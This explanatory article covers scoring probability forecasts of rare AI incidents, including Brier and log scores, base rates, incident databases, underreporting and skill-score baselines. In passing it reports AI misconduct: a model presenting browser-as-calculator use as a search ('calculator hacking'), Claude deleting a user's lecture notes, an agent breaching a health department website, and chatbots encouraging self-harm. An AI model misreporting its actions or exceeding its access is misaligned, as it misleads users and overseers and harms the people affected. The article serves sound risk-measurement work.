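# Scoring AI risk forecasts when dangerous outcomes are rare

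## Why forecasts of rare events earn good scores without skill

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services publish them for rain, seismologists for earthquakes and doctors for disease. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make them for misbehaviour by their own systems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often the company's language model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

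Forecast verification means checking forecasts against what happened, and meteorologists developed much of its method. Evaluators usually give each forecast a numerical score based on the stated probability and the outcome, then average the scores over many forecasts. A single forecast proves little. If a forecaster says 10% and the event happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten when the event occurs.

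Average scores are hard to interpret when the event almost never happens, because a forecaster who gives the same tiny probability every time, without looking at the cases, earns a nearly perfect score. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, warns in its guide to verification that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score (the most common score for probabilities) without any skill. Many of the AI failures that people most want to forecast are this rare.

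### Cases, scores and honest forecasts

A case is one opportunity for the event to happen, with one forecast and one outcome. It may be a day for rain, a patient for a disease, or one system in one month for an AI incident. Seismologists have to divide the map into cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes grids in which a case might combine a square of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees, a narrow band of magnitudes and a period of five years. The outcome is whether at least one earthquake falls within those limits. The base rate, which weather forecasters call climatology, is the share of cases in which the event happens. If it rains on 3 days out of 10, the base rate of rain is 30%.

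The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Write f for the stated probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over n cases,

Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (f − o)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of snow scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it snows and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is completely certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in 1950. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which are always equal, so it ran from 0 to 2, and older figures have to be halved before they are compared with modern ones.

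The log score is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of f scores −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. In the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, a 70% forecast of snow scores 0.357 if it snows and 1.204 if it does not. Lower is again better, but the score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its forecasters with the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

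Both are also proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, and states f. The score will be (1 − f)² with probability q and f² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

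The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

Brier (1950) wanted a score with this property. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* complained that existing systems tempted forecasters to hedge, that is, to forecast something other than what they expected because it would score better. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy with the first clear general statement of the idea, in 1956. Some natural scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that score, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% expects a penalty of 0.0198 for saying 1% and only 0.01 for saying 0%, and so has a reason to deny the risk altogether.

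### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good in two different ways. One is calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone.

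Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain before most wet days and 20% before most dry ones discriminates, even if both numbers are too high.

A forecaster can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated over the long run but does not discriminate between rainy and dry days. Someone who always doubles the true risk ranks the days correctly but is badly calibrated.

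### Four forecasters and 1,000 cases

In this invented example, each of 1,000 cases is one AI system in one month. Ten cases end in an incident, so the base rate is 1%. Four forecasters give a probability for every case.

Forecaster A always says 0%, and B always says 1%. C uses a warning sign that flags 60 of the systems as risky. C forecasts 10% for those 60 and 0.43% for the other 940, which match the actual incident rates (6 of 60 and 4 of 940). D sorts the systems by the same warning sign but gives much higher probabilities, 50% for the 60 and 2% for the 940.

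| Forecaster | Forecasts | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% for all 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.0100 |
| B | 1% for all 1,000 | 9.90 | 0.0099 |
| C | 10% for 60, 0.43% for 940 | 9.38 | 0.0094 |
| D | 50% for 60, 2% for 940 | 19.22 | 0.0192 |

Each of the 10 incidents adds a full point to A's total and the 990 quiet cases add nothing, so A's average score is 10 / 1,000 = 0.0100. For B, each incident adds 0.99² and each quiet case adds 0.01², for totals of 9.801 and 0.099. For C, the 60 risky cases add 6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1² = 5.40, and the other 940 add 3.98, nearly all of it from the 4 incidents among them. For D, each of the 60 risky cases adds 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not an incident occurs, for a total of 15, and the rest add 4.22.

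A common benchmark for these scores is 0.25, which a person gets by saying 50% every time, since the squared error is then 0.25 in every case. The University of Virginia Library guide calls this person a fence-sitter. All four forecasters look excellent by comparison. Even D, the worst of them, has less than a tenth of the fence-sitter's error, and A, who said only that incidents never happen, has one twenty-fifth of it.

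The differences among the four scores make even less sense. A safety team that inspected C's 60 systems would find 6 of the 10 coming incidents while looking at only 6% of the systems, yet C's score is just 0.0005 better than B's. D could give the team the same list but scores worst, well behind A, who couldn't tell the team which systems to inspect.

### The best constant forecast

The cause lies in what a constant forecast can earn. If a share p of the cases end in the event, and a forecaster says f for every one of them, the average Brier score follows from the same algebra as before, with the observed share p in place of the believed probability q:

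Brier score of a constant forecast = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate itself, which scores p(1 − p). Brier had this result in 1950, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives a short proof for yes-or-no events. B forecasts exactly the base rate and scores 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A misses the base rate by one percentage point, which adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the score. The fence-sitter misses it by 49 points, which adds 0.49², or 0.2401, for a total of 0.25.

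As p falls towards zero, so does p(1 − p). Always saying 50% still scores 0.25, so 0.25 is no longer a useful benchmark when events are rare.

| Base rate p | Score for always stating the base rate, p(1 − p) | Score for always saying 0%, which equals p | Score for always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 0.00009999 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

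Percentage correct has the same defect for yes-or-no forecasts. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored higher on this measure than the tornado forecasts John Finley issued in the United States in 1884.

Base rates as low as those in the lower rows of the table occur in practice. Serafini and colleagues use a true probability of 0.1% because it is close to what seismologists estimated for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there. Measured rates of AI misbehaviour can be lower still. Williams and colleagues found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, a base rate of 0.035%. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same study, the method cannot be expected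 to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For a behaviour at that limit, always forecasting 0% would earn a Brier score of 0.000005.

Errors vanish along with the scores. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, about 21 times too low, and the largest error that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4. Suppose that each response is a case and that a forecaster had given this rate as the probability for every one of them. The Brier score would be 0.0003520. A forecaster who somehow knew the true rate would have scored 0.0003519. The penalty for being wrong by a factor of 21 is about one ten-millionth. (Williams and colleagues did not score their forecasts this way; they mostly looked at the ratio between the two rates, where the error is plain to see.)

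As incidents become rarer, the gain from real insight shrinks even faster than the scores do. C's warning sign picks out 6% of the cases and catches 60% of the incidents. With an equally good sign for incidents with a base rate of 0.1%, C would forecast 1% for the flagged cases and about 0.04% for the others, and would beat the best constant forecast by only 0.000005. A tenfold drop in the base rate cuts the gain a hundredfold because the gain depends on the squared distance between C's forecasts and the base rate. The gain is easy to see when events are common. Brier's example used ten real forecasts of rain from a period when it rained three times. The best constant forecast would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, and the forecaster scored 0.095.

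By the same algebra, D does worse than A because its forecasts were further from the incident rate in both groups. Among the 60 risky cases the rate was 10%, so D missed by 40 points and A by 10. Among the other 940 the rate was 0.43%, and D forecast 2% while A forecast 0%. In general, a flat 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability, a rule Serafini and colleagues state for earthquakes. When the true probability is 0.1%, a flat 0% therefore has a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%.

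### Comparing scores from different sets of cases

The base rate affects the score so much that a comparison between two forecasters can easily become a comparison between their sets of cases. Hoessly separates the effect of the base rate from the effect of forecasting error. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the forecaster always states it correctly, the expected Brier score gets worse by 0.07. If the risk stays at 10% but the forecaster says 20%, the expected score gets worse by only 0.01, one-seventh as much.

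Hoessly also ran simulations in which the true risks were known, using risk models built from American health-survey data. Forecasts that gave each person's true probability of smoking, which had a base rate of about 26%, had a median Brier score of 0.168. Forecasts of osteoporosis, which had a base rate of 7%, got a better (lower) score of 0.064, even though Hoessly had deliberately made them ten percentage points too high. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

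When incidents are rare, the differences need not be nearly as large as those between smoking and osteoporosis. If B keeps forecasting 1% for another 1,000 cases and there are 9 incidents instead of 10, B's score is 0.0089, which is better than C's 0.0094 on the first set. Having one fewer incident improved B's score more than using the warning sign improved C's.

A skilled forecaster can also score close to p(1 − p). If 10% and 0.43% are the true risks of the two groups, then C has stated the exact risk of every system, and because the Brier score is proper, no forecaster can expect to do better. C's improvement of 0.0005 over the constant forecast is therefore the largest that any forecaster could expect. Hoessly found the same pattern in the osteoporosis model, where perfect forecasts for 1,000 patients beat the constant by a median of 0.011.

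### Two questions behind the average

An average Brier score of 0.0094 therefore does not show whether the forecaster outperforms a constant forecast or whether the forecaster can tell risky cases from safe ones.

An evaluator can answer the first question only by comparing a forecaster's score with that of a constant forecast on the same cases, as skill scores do. Here C beats the best constant, A falls just short of it and D falls far short. Answering the second question requires examining what makes up the average score, for instance by splitting it into one part for calibration and another for how well the forecasts sort the cases. C and D sort the cases equally well, while A and B do not sort them at all.

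The two answers differ only for D, and the difference matters in practice. D is poorly calibrated, but with enough past cases an evaluator could correct this by reading every 50% as 10% and every 2% as 0.43%, which would make D's forecasts match C's. No such correction could help A or B, because each gave the same forecasts for systems that failed as for systems that did not.

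## Defining the incident, the cases and the record of outcomes

The scores for forecasters A to D depend on knowing which 10 of the 1,000 cases ended in an incident. No instrument records AI incidents the way a rain gauge records rain, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Before anyone forecasts, the evaluator has to define the event, set its minimum severity and time window, specify what counts as one case, and name who will decide whether the event happened.

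*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for most of these definitions. It counts how many events of a given kind happen per period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. In one of the paper's examples, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

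The definition of an incident also needs a severity threshold, because without one "an AI incident" covers a wide range of events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates incidents from serious incidents and disasters in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). In November 2026 the OECD's public database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, listed as an incident a case in which Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although the professor got the files back.

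The choice of judge matters because many cases are doubtful. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 failures and security flaws involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. They considered the agent's causal role debatable in 113 of the records. Real harm had occurred in 33% of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, but that figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the doubtful records were settled. An evaluator should therefore name the judges in advance, give them a rule for doubtful cases and hide the forecasts from them.

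### How the unit changes the base rate

Suppose 100 AI systems are in use and each independently has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any month. About 12 incidents will happen in a year, but the base rate still depends on what the evaluator counts as a case.

| One case is | Cases in a year | Base rate | Brier score for always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system in one month | 1,200 | 1% | 0.0099 |
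| One system in one year | 100 | 11.4% | 0.101 |
| All systems in one month | 12 | 63.4% | 0.232 |
| All systems in one year | 1 | 99.9994% | 0.000006 |

If each of 100 systems has an independent 1% chance of a serious incident each month, a given system has a 0.99¹², or 88.6%, chance of getting through a year without one, and an 11.4% chance of having at least one. The chance that all 100 systems get through a single month is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. A forecaster could therefore consistently answer 99.9994% to "Will any of the 100 systems have a serious incident this year?" and 1% to "Will this system have a serious incident this month?"

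The yearly question produces only one outcome, so it can't be used to test whether a forecaster knows which systems are dangerous. The monthly question for each system can be used for this, but somebody has to establish the outcome of all 1,200 cases, including those with no reported incident. It also gives equal weight to a chatbot with a billion users and a tool in one hospital, so an evaluator might prefer to count incidents per million conversations. If one faulty update can affect many systems at once, incidents cluster and more months pass without any, which lowers the base rates for questions that cover all systems together.

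### Two public records of AI incidents

Most public forecasts of AI incidents rely on one of two databases. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on people to submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort articles from a news service that processes more than 150,000 a day.

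| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models |
| Entries in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Incident numbers up to at least 1,836 in late November 2026 | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |

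Definitions differ most on borderline cases. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The guide excludes model errors confined to testing, as well as forecasts and speculative scenarios with no actual event.

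The OECD's hazard category is much looser. On 10 November 2026, the monitor's hazards included a prediction that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a warning by Bulgaria's ombudsman about a proposed law on automated reviews of disability decisions. Neither describes an event that the AI Incident Database would normally accept.

Definitions also change over time. According to the AI Incident Database, its own set of rules is growing, whereas aviation uses clear definitions. The database's editors issued a much expanded guide on 1 October 2026. Anyone forecasting the database's contents should state which edition of the rules applies.

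### Why a count is not a rate

A rate is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities, and neither database records the opportunities. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often that use causes harm.

Their chatbot example shows that the number of harms can rise while the rate falls. A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From company figures and surveys, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations about suicide or self-harm had grown from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those with a harmful response had grown from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues were only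 59% confident that use had grown while harm per use had fallen.

Repeated coverage inflates counts too. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). That is about four reports per incident, but the number varies widely. The database's *Large language model developers* page lists 45 for a single school shooting in British Columbia. Editors group all of these under one entry. The OECD's software groups reports less reliably. It gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles will probably appear as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for their chatbot example and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual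 cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

Counts also depend on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, based on the range given in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026. About 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains in the *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for those months that reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo had prompted a search through past local news. The cluster reflects one editor's research and doesn't measure how often such incidents happen there.

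Aviation has the same difficulty despite decades of experience. Crews and controllers voluntarily report problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff combine several reports of one event into a single incident, as the AI databases try to do, but this does not account for events that nobody reported. Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA, the reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

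### Two forecasts of incident counts

In February 2026, Good Judgment Open asked how many incidents and hazards in "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology" the OECD would report for February to May. Good Judgment's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) gave totals of 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Early forecasters put a 72.5% probability on a total between 105 and 134.

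The question is well specified, with a fixed window, five answers that do not overlap and a named source for the outcome. But it scores predictions of what the monitor will contain, which is a poor guide to how many patients AI will harm. The monitor lists the Bulgarian ombudsman's warning under healthcare, and such a warning adds as much to the total as a patient's death. Someone who understood news coverage and the OECD's software could predict the total well while knowing nothing about hospitals. The past totals are also hard to interpret, because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. Part of the rise from 59 to 103 may come from that change.

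The other forecast came from a hackathon team, who trained a statistical model on the AI Incident Database and predicted that the yearly number of recorded incidents could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. Their model assumes exponential growth, allows the growth rate to change around 2021 and gives recent years extra weight. To test it, the team trained it on earlier years and had it predict 2022 to 2024. It did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when the count surged, but did not beat that average every time.

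The team describe their results as forecasts of recorded incidents, which are all an evaluator could score. They report that one person compiled half of the database's reports. The prediction could therefore come true because more volunteers joined, or fail because that person stopped, even if the harm AI causes stayed the same. They also used a type of model based on the assumption that incidents occur independently, but a search like the one in Kosovo adds many related entries at once.

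An evaluator would also have to decide when to read the 2030 total. Editors often add incidents years late (one added in mid-2026 is dated January 2020), so the total will keep growing after the year ends. Forecasting harm itself would require asking a different question, such as how many harmful responses occur per million conversations, and measuring actual use to answer it.

### When half the incidents go unrecorded

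Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which an incident can drop out of the record. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record of it and report it, and then a database must pick up the report and find it within scope. If 90% of incidents survived each stage, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, would survive all six. Some kinds of incident are lost more often than others. A database is likely to include a chatbot's shocking reply to an English speaker, but unlikely to include a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

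Suppose the record contains only 5 of the 10 incidents in the 1,000-case example, with half missing from both the flagged and unflagged groups. It includes 3 of the 6 incidents among the 60 flagged systems and 2 of the 4 among the other 940, so the evaluator calculates incident rates of 5% and 0.21%. Forecaster C's forecasts of 10% and 0.43% were correct, but they now appear to overstate the risk twofold in both groups.

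| Forecaster | Brier score with all 10 incidents | Brier score with 5 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A, always 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| B, always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| C, 10% or 0.43% | 0.0094 | 0.0050 |
| D, 50% or 2% | 0.0192 | 0.0173 |

Everyone's score improves because the record contains fewer incidents, but C loses the lead over A and B. The three tie because B's and C's forecasts are now exactly twice the recorded rates, and a flat 0% scores better than any forecast higher than that. If more than half of the incidents went missing in this even way, A would beat both B and C. A forecaster who gave 5% and 0.21%, half the real risk, would score 0.0048 and look better than C.

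C's ability to sort the systems is still visible, because 60% of the recorded incidents (3 of 5) come from the flagged group, the same share as before. This changes if people look harder for incidents in some systems than in others. If a safety team inspects only the flagged systems, it might record 5 of their 6 incidents while all 4 incidents elsewhere go unnoticed. C's warning sign would then appear to catch 100% of incidents instead of the true 60%.

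An evaluator who knew that half of all incidents reached the record could halve C's forecasts before scoring them, but in practice nobody knows the share. Epidemiologists sometimes use the overlap between separate lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Kumar and colleagues warn against making this estimate from their own duplicates, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. A more dependable check is to choose some cases at random and investigate each one thoroughly, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

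### What reporting laws add

Mandatory reporting could reduce the losses, at least where companies know about an incident and would not otherwise report it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers only a few developers and is limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027.

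So far these laws have done little to help people outside government score forecasts. As of May 2026 none of them required publication of individual reports, and Mengesha and colleagues thought that current and forthcoming rules were unlikely to add much to public data on incidents. They also criticised the EU's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. More governments may introduce reporting rules. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor carried news that Australia would create a regulator with powers to demand rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June.

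A regulator that receives confidential reports could score forecasts privately and publish only the scores. SB 53's narrow scope would help, because the regulator could list the developers the law covers and count each developer in each month as one case. Ten developers would give 120 cases a year. In each case, the regulator would know that an incident could have occurred and that the developer was legally required to report it.

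## Choosing the baseline a forecaster must beat

A regulator with 120 such cases a year could give every forecaster an average Brier score, but would also need a baseline, a simple forecast that requires no insight, scored on the same cases. A skill score combines the two results:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score).

A skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number, with no lower limit. When error is measured by the Brier score, the result is called the Brier skill score.

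If the baseline is B, who always says 1%, A's skill score in the 1,000-case example is 1 − 0.0100/0.0099, or about −0.01. C scores about 0.05 and D about −0.94, meaning that C's error is about 5% lower than B's and D's is nearly twice B's. These scores separate the forecasters much more clearly than the raw scores did, but they don't reflect the fact that D sorts the systems as well as C does.

A different baseline would change the results. D has a skill score of 0.92 against a forecaster who always says 50%. D's skill score is only 0.03 against an unskilled forecaster who picks 1% of the systems at random and forecasts 100% for those and 0% for the rest, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.0198. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that proper scores of the usual kind, which average over separate cases, cannot give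 all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. They suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast.

### Reading the ratio

The skill score becomes unstable when the baseline's score is close to zero, because even a small error is then large relative to the baseline's score. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 100 systems over ten months, with six systems flagged each month, and an evaluator calculates a skill score for each month against a constant forecast of 1%.

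| What happens in the month | Baseline's sum of squared errors | C's sum of squared errors | C's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.010 | 0.062 | −5.2 |
| One incident, in a flagged system | 0.990 | 0.862 | 0.13 |
| One incident, in another system | 0.990 | 1.053 | −0.06 |

If 10% and 0.43% are the true risks, about 36% of months will pass without an incident. In each of those months, C gets a skill score of −5.2 for having warned about six systems. C's average monthly skill score will probably be far below zero, even though C beats the baseline over the ten months together. A baseline of 0% would be even worse, because it has zero error in a month without incidents and the evaluator would have to divide by zero. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group's guide warns that the Brier skill score is unstable in small data sets and that rarer events require more cases. Evaluators can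 reduce the problem by adding up the errors over the whole period and dividing once.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, raises a more general objection to the ratio. A skill score of 1 requires a forecaster to know every outcome with certainty, which is usually impossible. C's forecasts may already be the best possible, even though a score of 0.05 makes it look as if 95% of the possible improvement remains. If they are, dividing C's improvement by the largest improvement possible would give C a score of 1, but Wheatcroft points out that in practice nobody knows how well the best possible probability forecast would score.

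The ratio is also biased. Wheatcroft takes two forecasters who predict a quantity, such as a temperature, with equally large random errors. Over N forecasts, the expected skill score of one against the other is 1 − N/(N − 2) instead of 0. This is −0.25 for ten forecasts and about −0.02 for a hundred. The bias arises because the score divides by the baseline's error. When the baseline has a lucky run, its small error makes the score very negative, but an unlucky run cannot make the score equally positive. Wheatcroft also found a bias in simulations with Brier scores. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008), in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that the Brier skill score against the base rate is biased, while the Brier score itself is not.

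Wheatcroft also objects that a 25% cut in the average *squared* distance between forecast and outcome is harder to interpret than a 25% cut in the average distance, and does not make the forecasts 25% more useful. Wheatcroft therefore prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which has no such bias. But readers cannot tell whether C's lead of 0.0005 over B is large unless they also know that the baseline scored 0.0099. An evaluator who publishes both raw scores lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

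### Four simple baselines

The most common baseline is the long-run base rate. It is hardest to beat when the risk is stable, or when the forecast is for a time so far ahead that recent events are little help in predicting it.

Another baseline is the rate in the last period. Weather forecasters call this persistence, and Northern Vermont University's *The "Climatology" Technique*, a set of course notes, describes it as hard to beat for forecasts minutes to hours ahead. For AI, last month's rate of a type of misbehaviour is a strong baseline as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its safeguards. It is weaker when a new model is released, although OpenAI used a previous rate as a baseline for its forecasts of misbehaviour.

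Extrapolating a trend works best while growth is steady and worst just after it stops. Suppose that 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8% of cases ended in an incident in three successive years. The long-run base rate is 0.6%, the last rate is 0.8%, and a straight line through the three points gives 1.0% for next year. The trend forecast will be exactly right if the rise continues at the same pace, but it will be the worst of the three if developers fix the problem and the rate drops back to 0.6%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for forecasts of global catastrophes and related developments, and its organisers later compared the participants with simple algorithms.

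In weather forecasting, the best combination of the base rate and the last observed value is a more accurate baseline than either alone. Meteorologists had known this for about 30 years when Murphy (1992) wrote *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, but few evaluators used it. Murphy noted general agreement that the baseline should be the most accurate naive method, and he expected the skill scores of many weather forecasts to fall if evaluators adopted the combination.

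The algebra is short when the baseline uses each system's own history. Let p be the base rate and r the correlation between a system's outcomes in successive months, with each outcome counted as 1 or 0. The expected Brier scores are:

- always stating the base rate: p(1 − p)
- repeating the system's last outcome as 0% or 100%: 2(1 − r) × p(1 − p)
- the best linear mix, p + r × (last outcome − p): (1 − r²) × p(1 − p)

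Repeating the last outcome beats the base rate only if r is above 0.5. The mix is at least as good as both for any r between 0 and 1. If r were 0.3 in the 1,000-case example, the mix would forecast about 31% for a system that had an incident last month and 0.7% for the rest, and its expected score would be 0.0090. C scored 0.0094, so its skill score would fall from 0.05 to −0.04. Any correlation above about 0.23 would eliminate C's lead. An evaluator who used only a constant baseline would credit C with insight, even though anyone could have done better by applying a rule to last month's records.

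When events are rare, the choice between constant baselines barely affects the Brier skill score. If 10 of 1,000 cases are events, changing the baseline from 1% to 0.6% raises its Brier score from 0.0099 to 0.00992. The choice matters much more when forecasters predict the rate itself.

Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a mixed baseline for El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. It combines the usual conditions, the current conditions and the latest monthly trend. They left out physics so that a physics-based model would have to beat the baseline to show that its physics helped. Sophisticated models sometimes fail to beat even persistence, an easier baseline that assumes current conditions will continue. Landsea and Knaff (2000) recount an evaluation of forecasts for the 1997–98 El Niño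 in which most models did well against persistence but some did worse than it.

Forecasting war resembles forecasting rare AI incidents. The VIEWS project forecasts deaths in armed conflict, in some cases for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the monthly count is zero in 99% of observations at that scale. In an earlier VIEWS competition to forecast the change in deaths, most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change.

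*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) compares a later machine-learning model with several simple baselines. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities by adding up the squared errors at every possible threshold. From the published scores for the version trained on all regions together, the skill scores are:

| Baseline for each square | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
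|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observed count | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Always zero deaths | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Its own counts over 12 months | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Counts over 12 months, with neighbouring squares | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

In 2018 the same forecasts had two-thirds less error than one baseline and a tenth less than another. The last observed count was the weakest baseline every year, which is unsurprising because it uses one month's deaths as the forecast for a whole year that begins two months later. Always forecasting zero was the strongest of the four baselines in 2018, but recent local history was the strongest in the next three years. An evaluator who picked a single baseline from the 2018 results would therefore have set too easy a test for 2019.

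### Setting the baseline in advance

B has an advantage over any real forecaster because its 1% forecast is exactly the share of incidents in the 1,000 cases, which nobody could know until the last month was over. Evaluators often use the base rate of the scored cases because it requires no other data, but it is the best constant forecast, which can only be identified with hindsight.

This matters more when there are few cases. If every case independently has the same risk, the expected Brier score for forecasting the sample's own base rate is lower than for forecasting the true risk by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of cases. The difference is 0.1% with 1,000 cases and 5% with 20, which is about the size of C's whole advantage. Hindsight also helps the baseline when the risk changes. A forecaster who says 1% based on past experience, in a year when 10% of cases end in an incident,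 gets a skill score of −0.09 against that year's base rate.

Using the base rate of the scored cases as the baseline also gives forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the Brier skill score remains proper if the base rate comes from other data, because the baseline's expected score, p(1 − p), is then fixed. If the base rate comes from the scored cases, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. The baseline gets a low score on sets of cases with few incidents, and dividing by that low score makes errors in those sets count for more. For example, a forecaster may believe that each of 1,000 cases has an independent 1% risk and have to give one figure for all of them. Excluding the very unlikely sets with no incident, the forecaster gets the best expected skill score by saying about 0.89%. The reward for understating the risk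 is larger when fewer incidents are expected.

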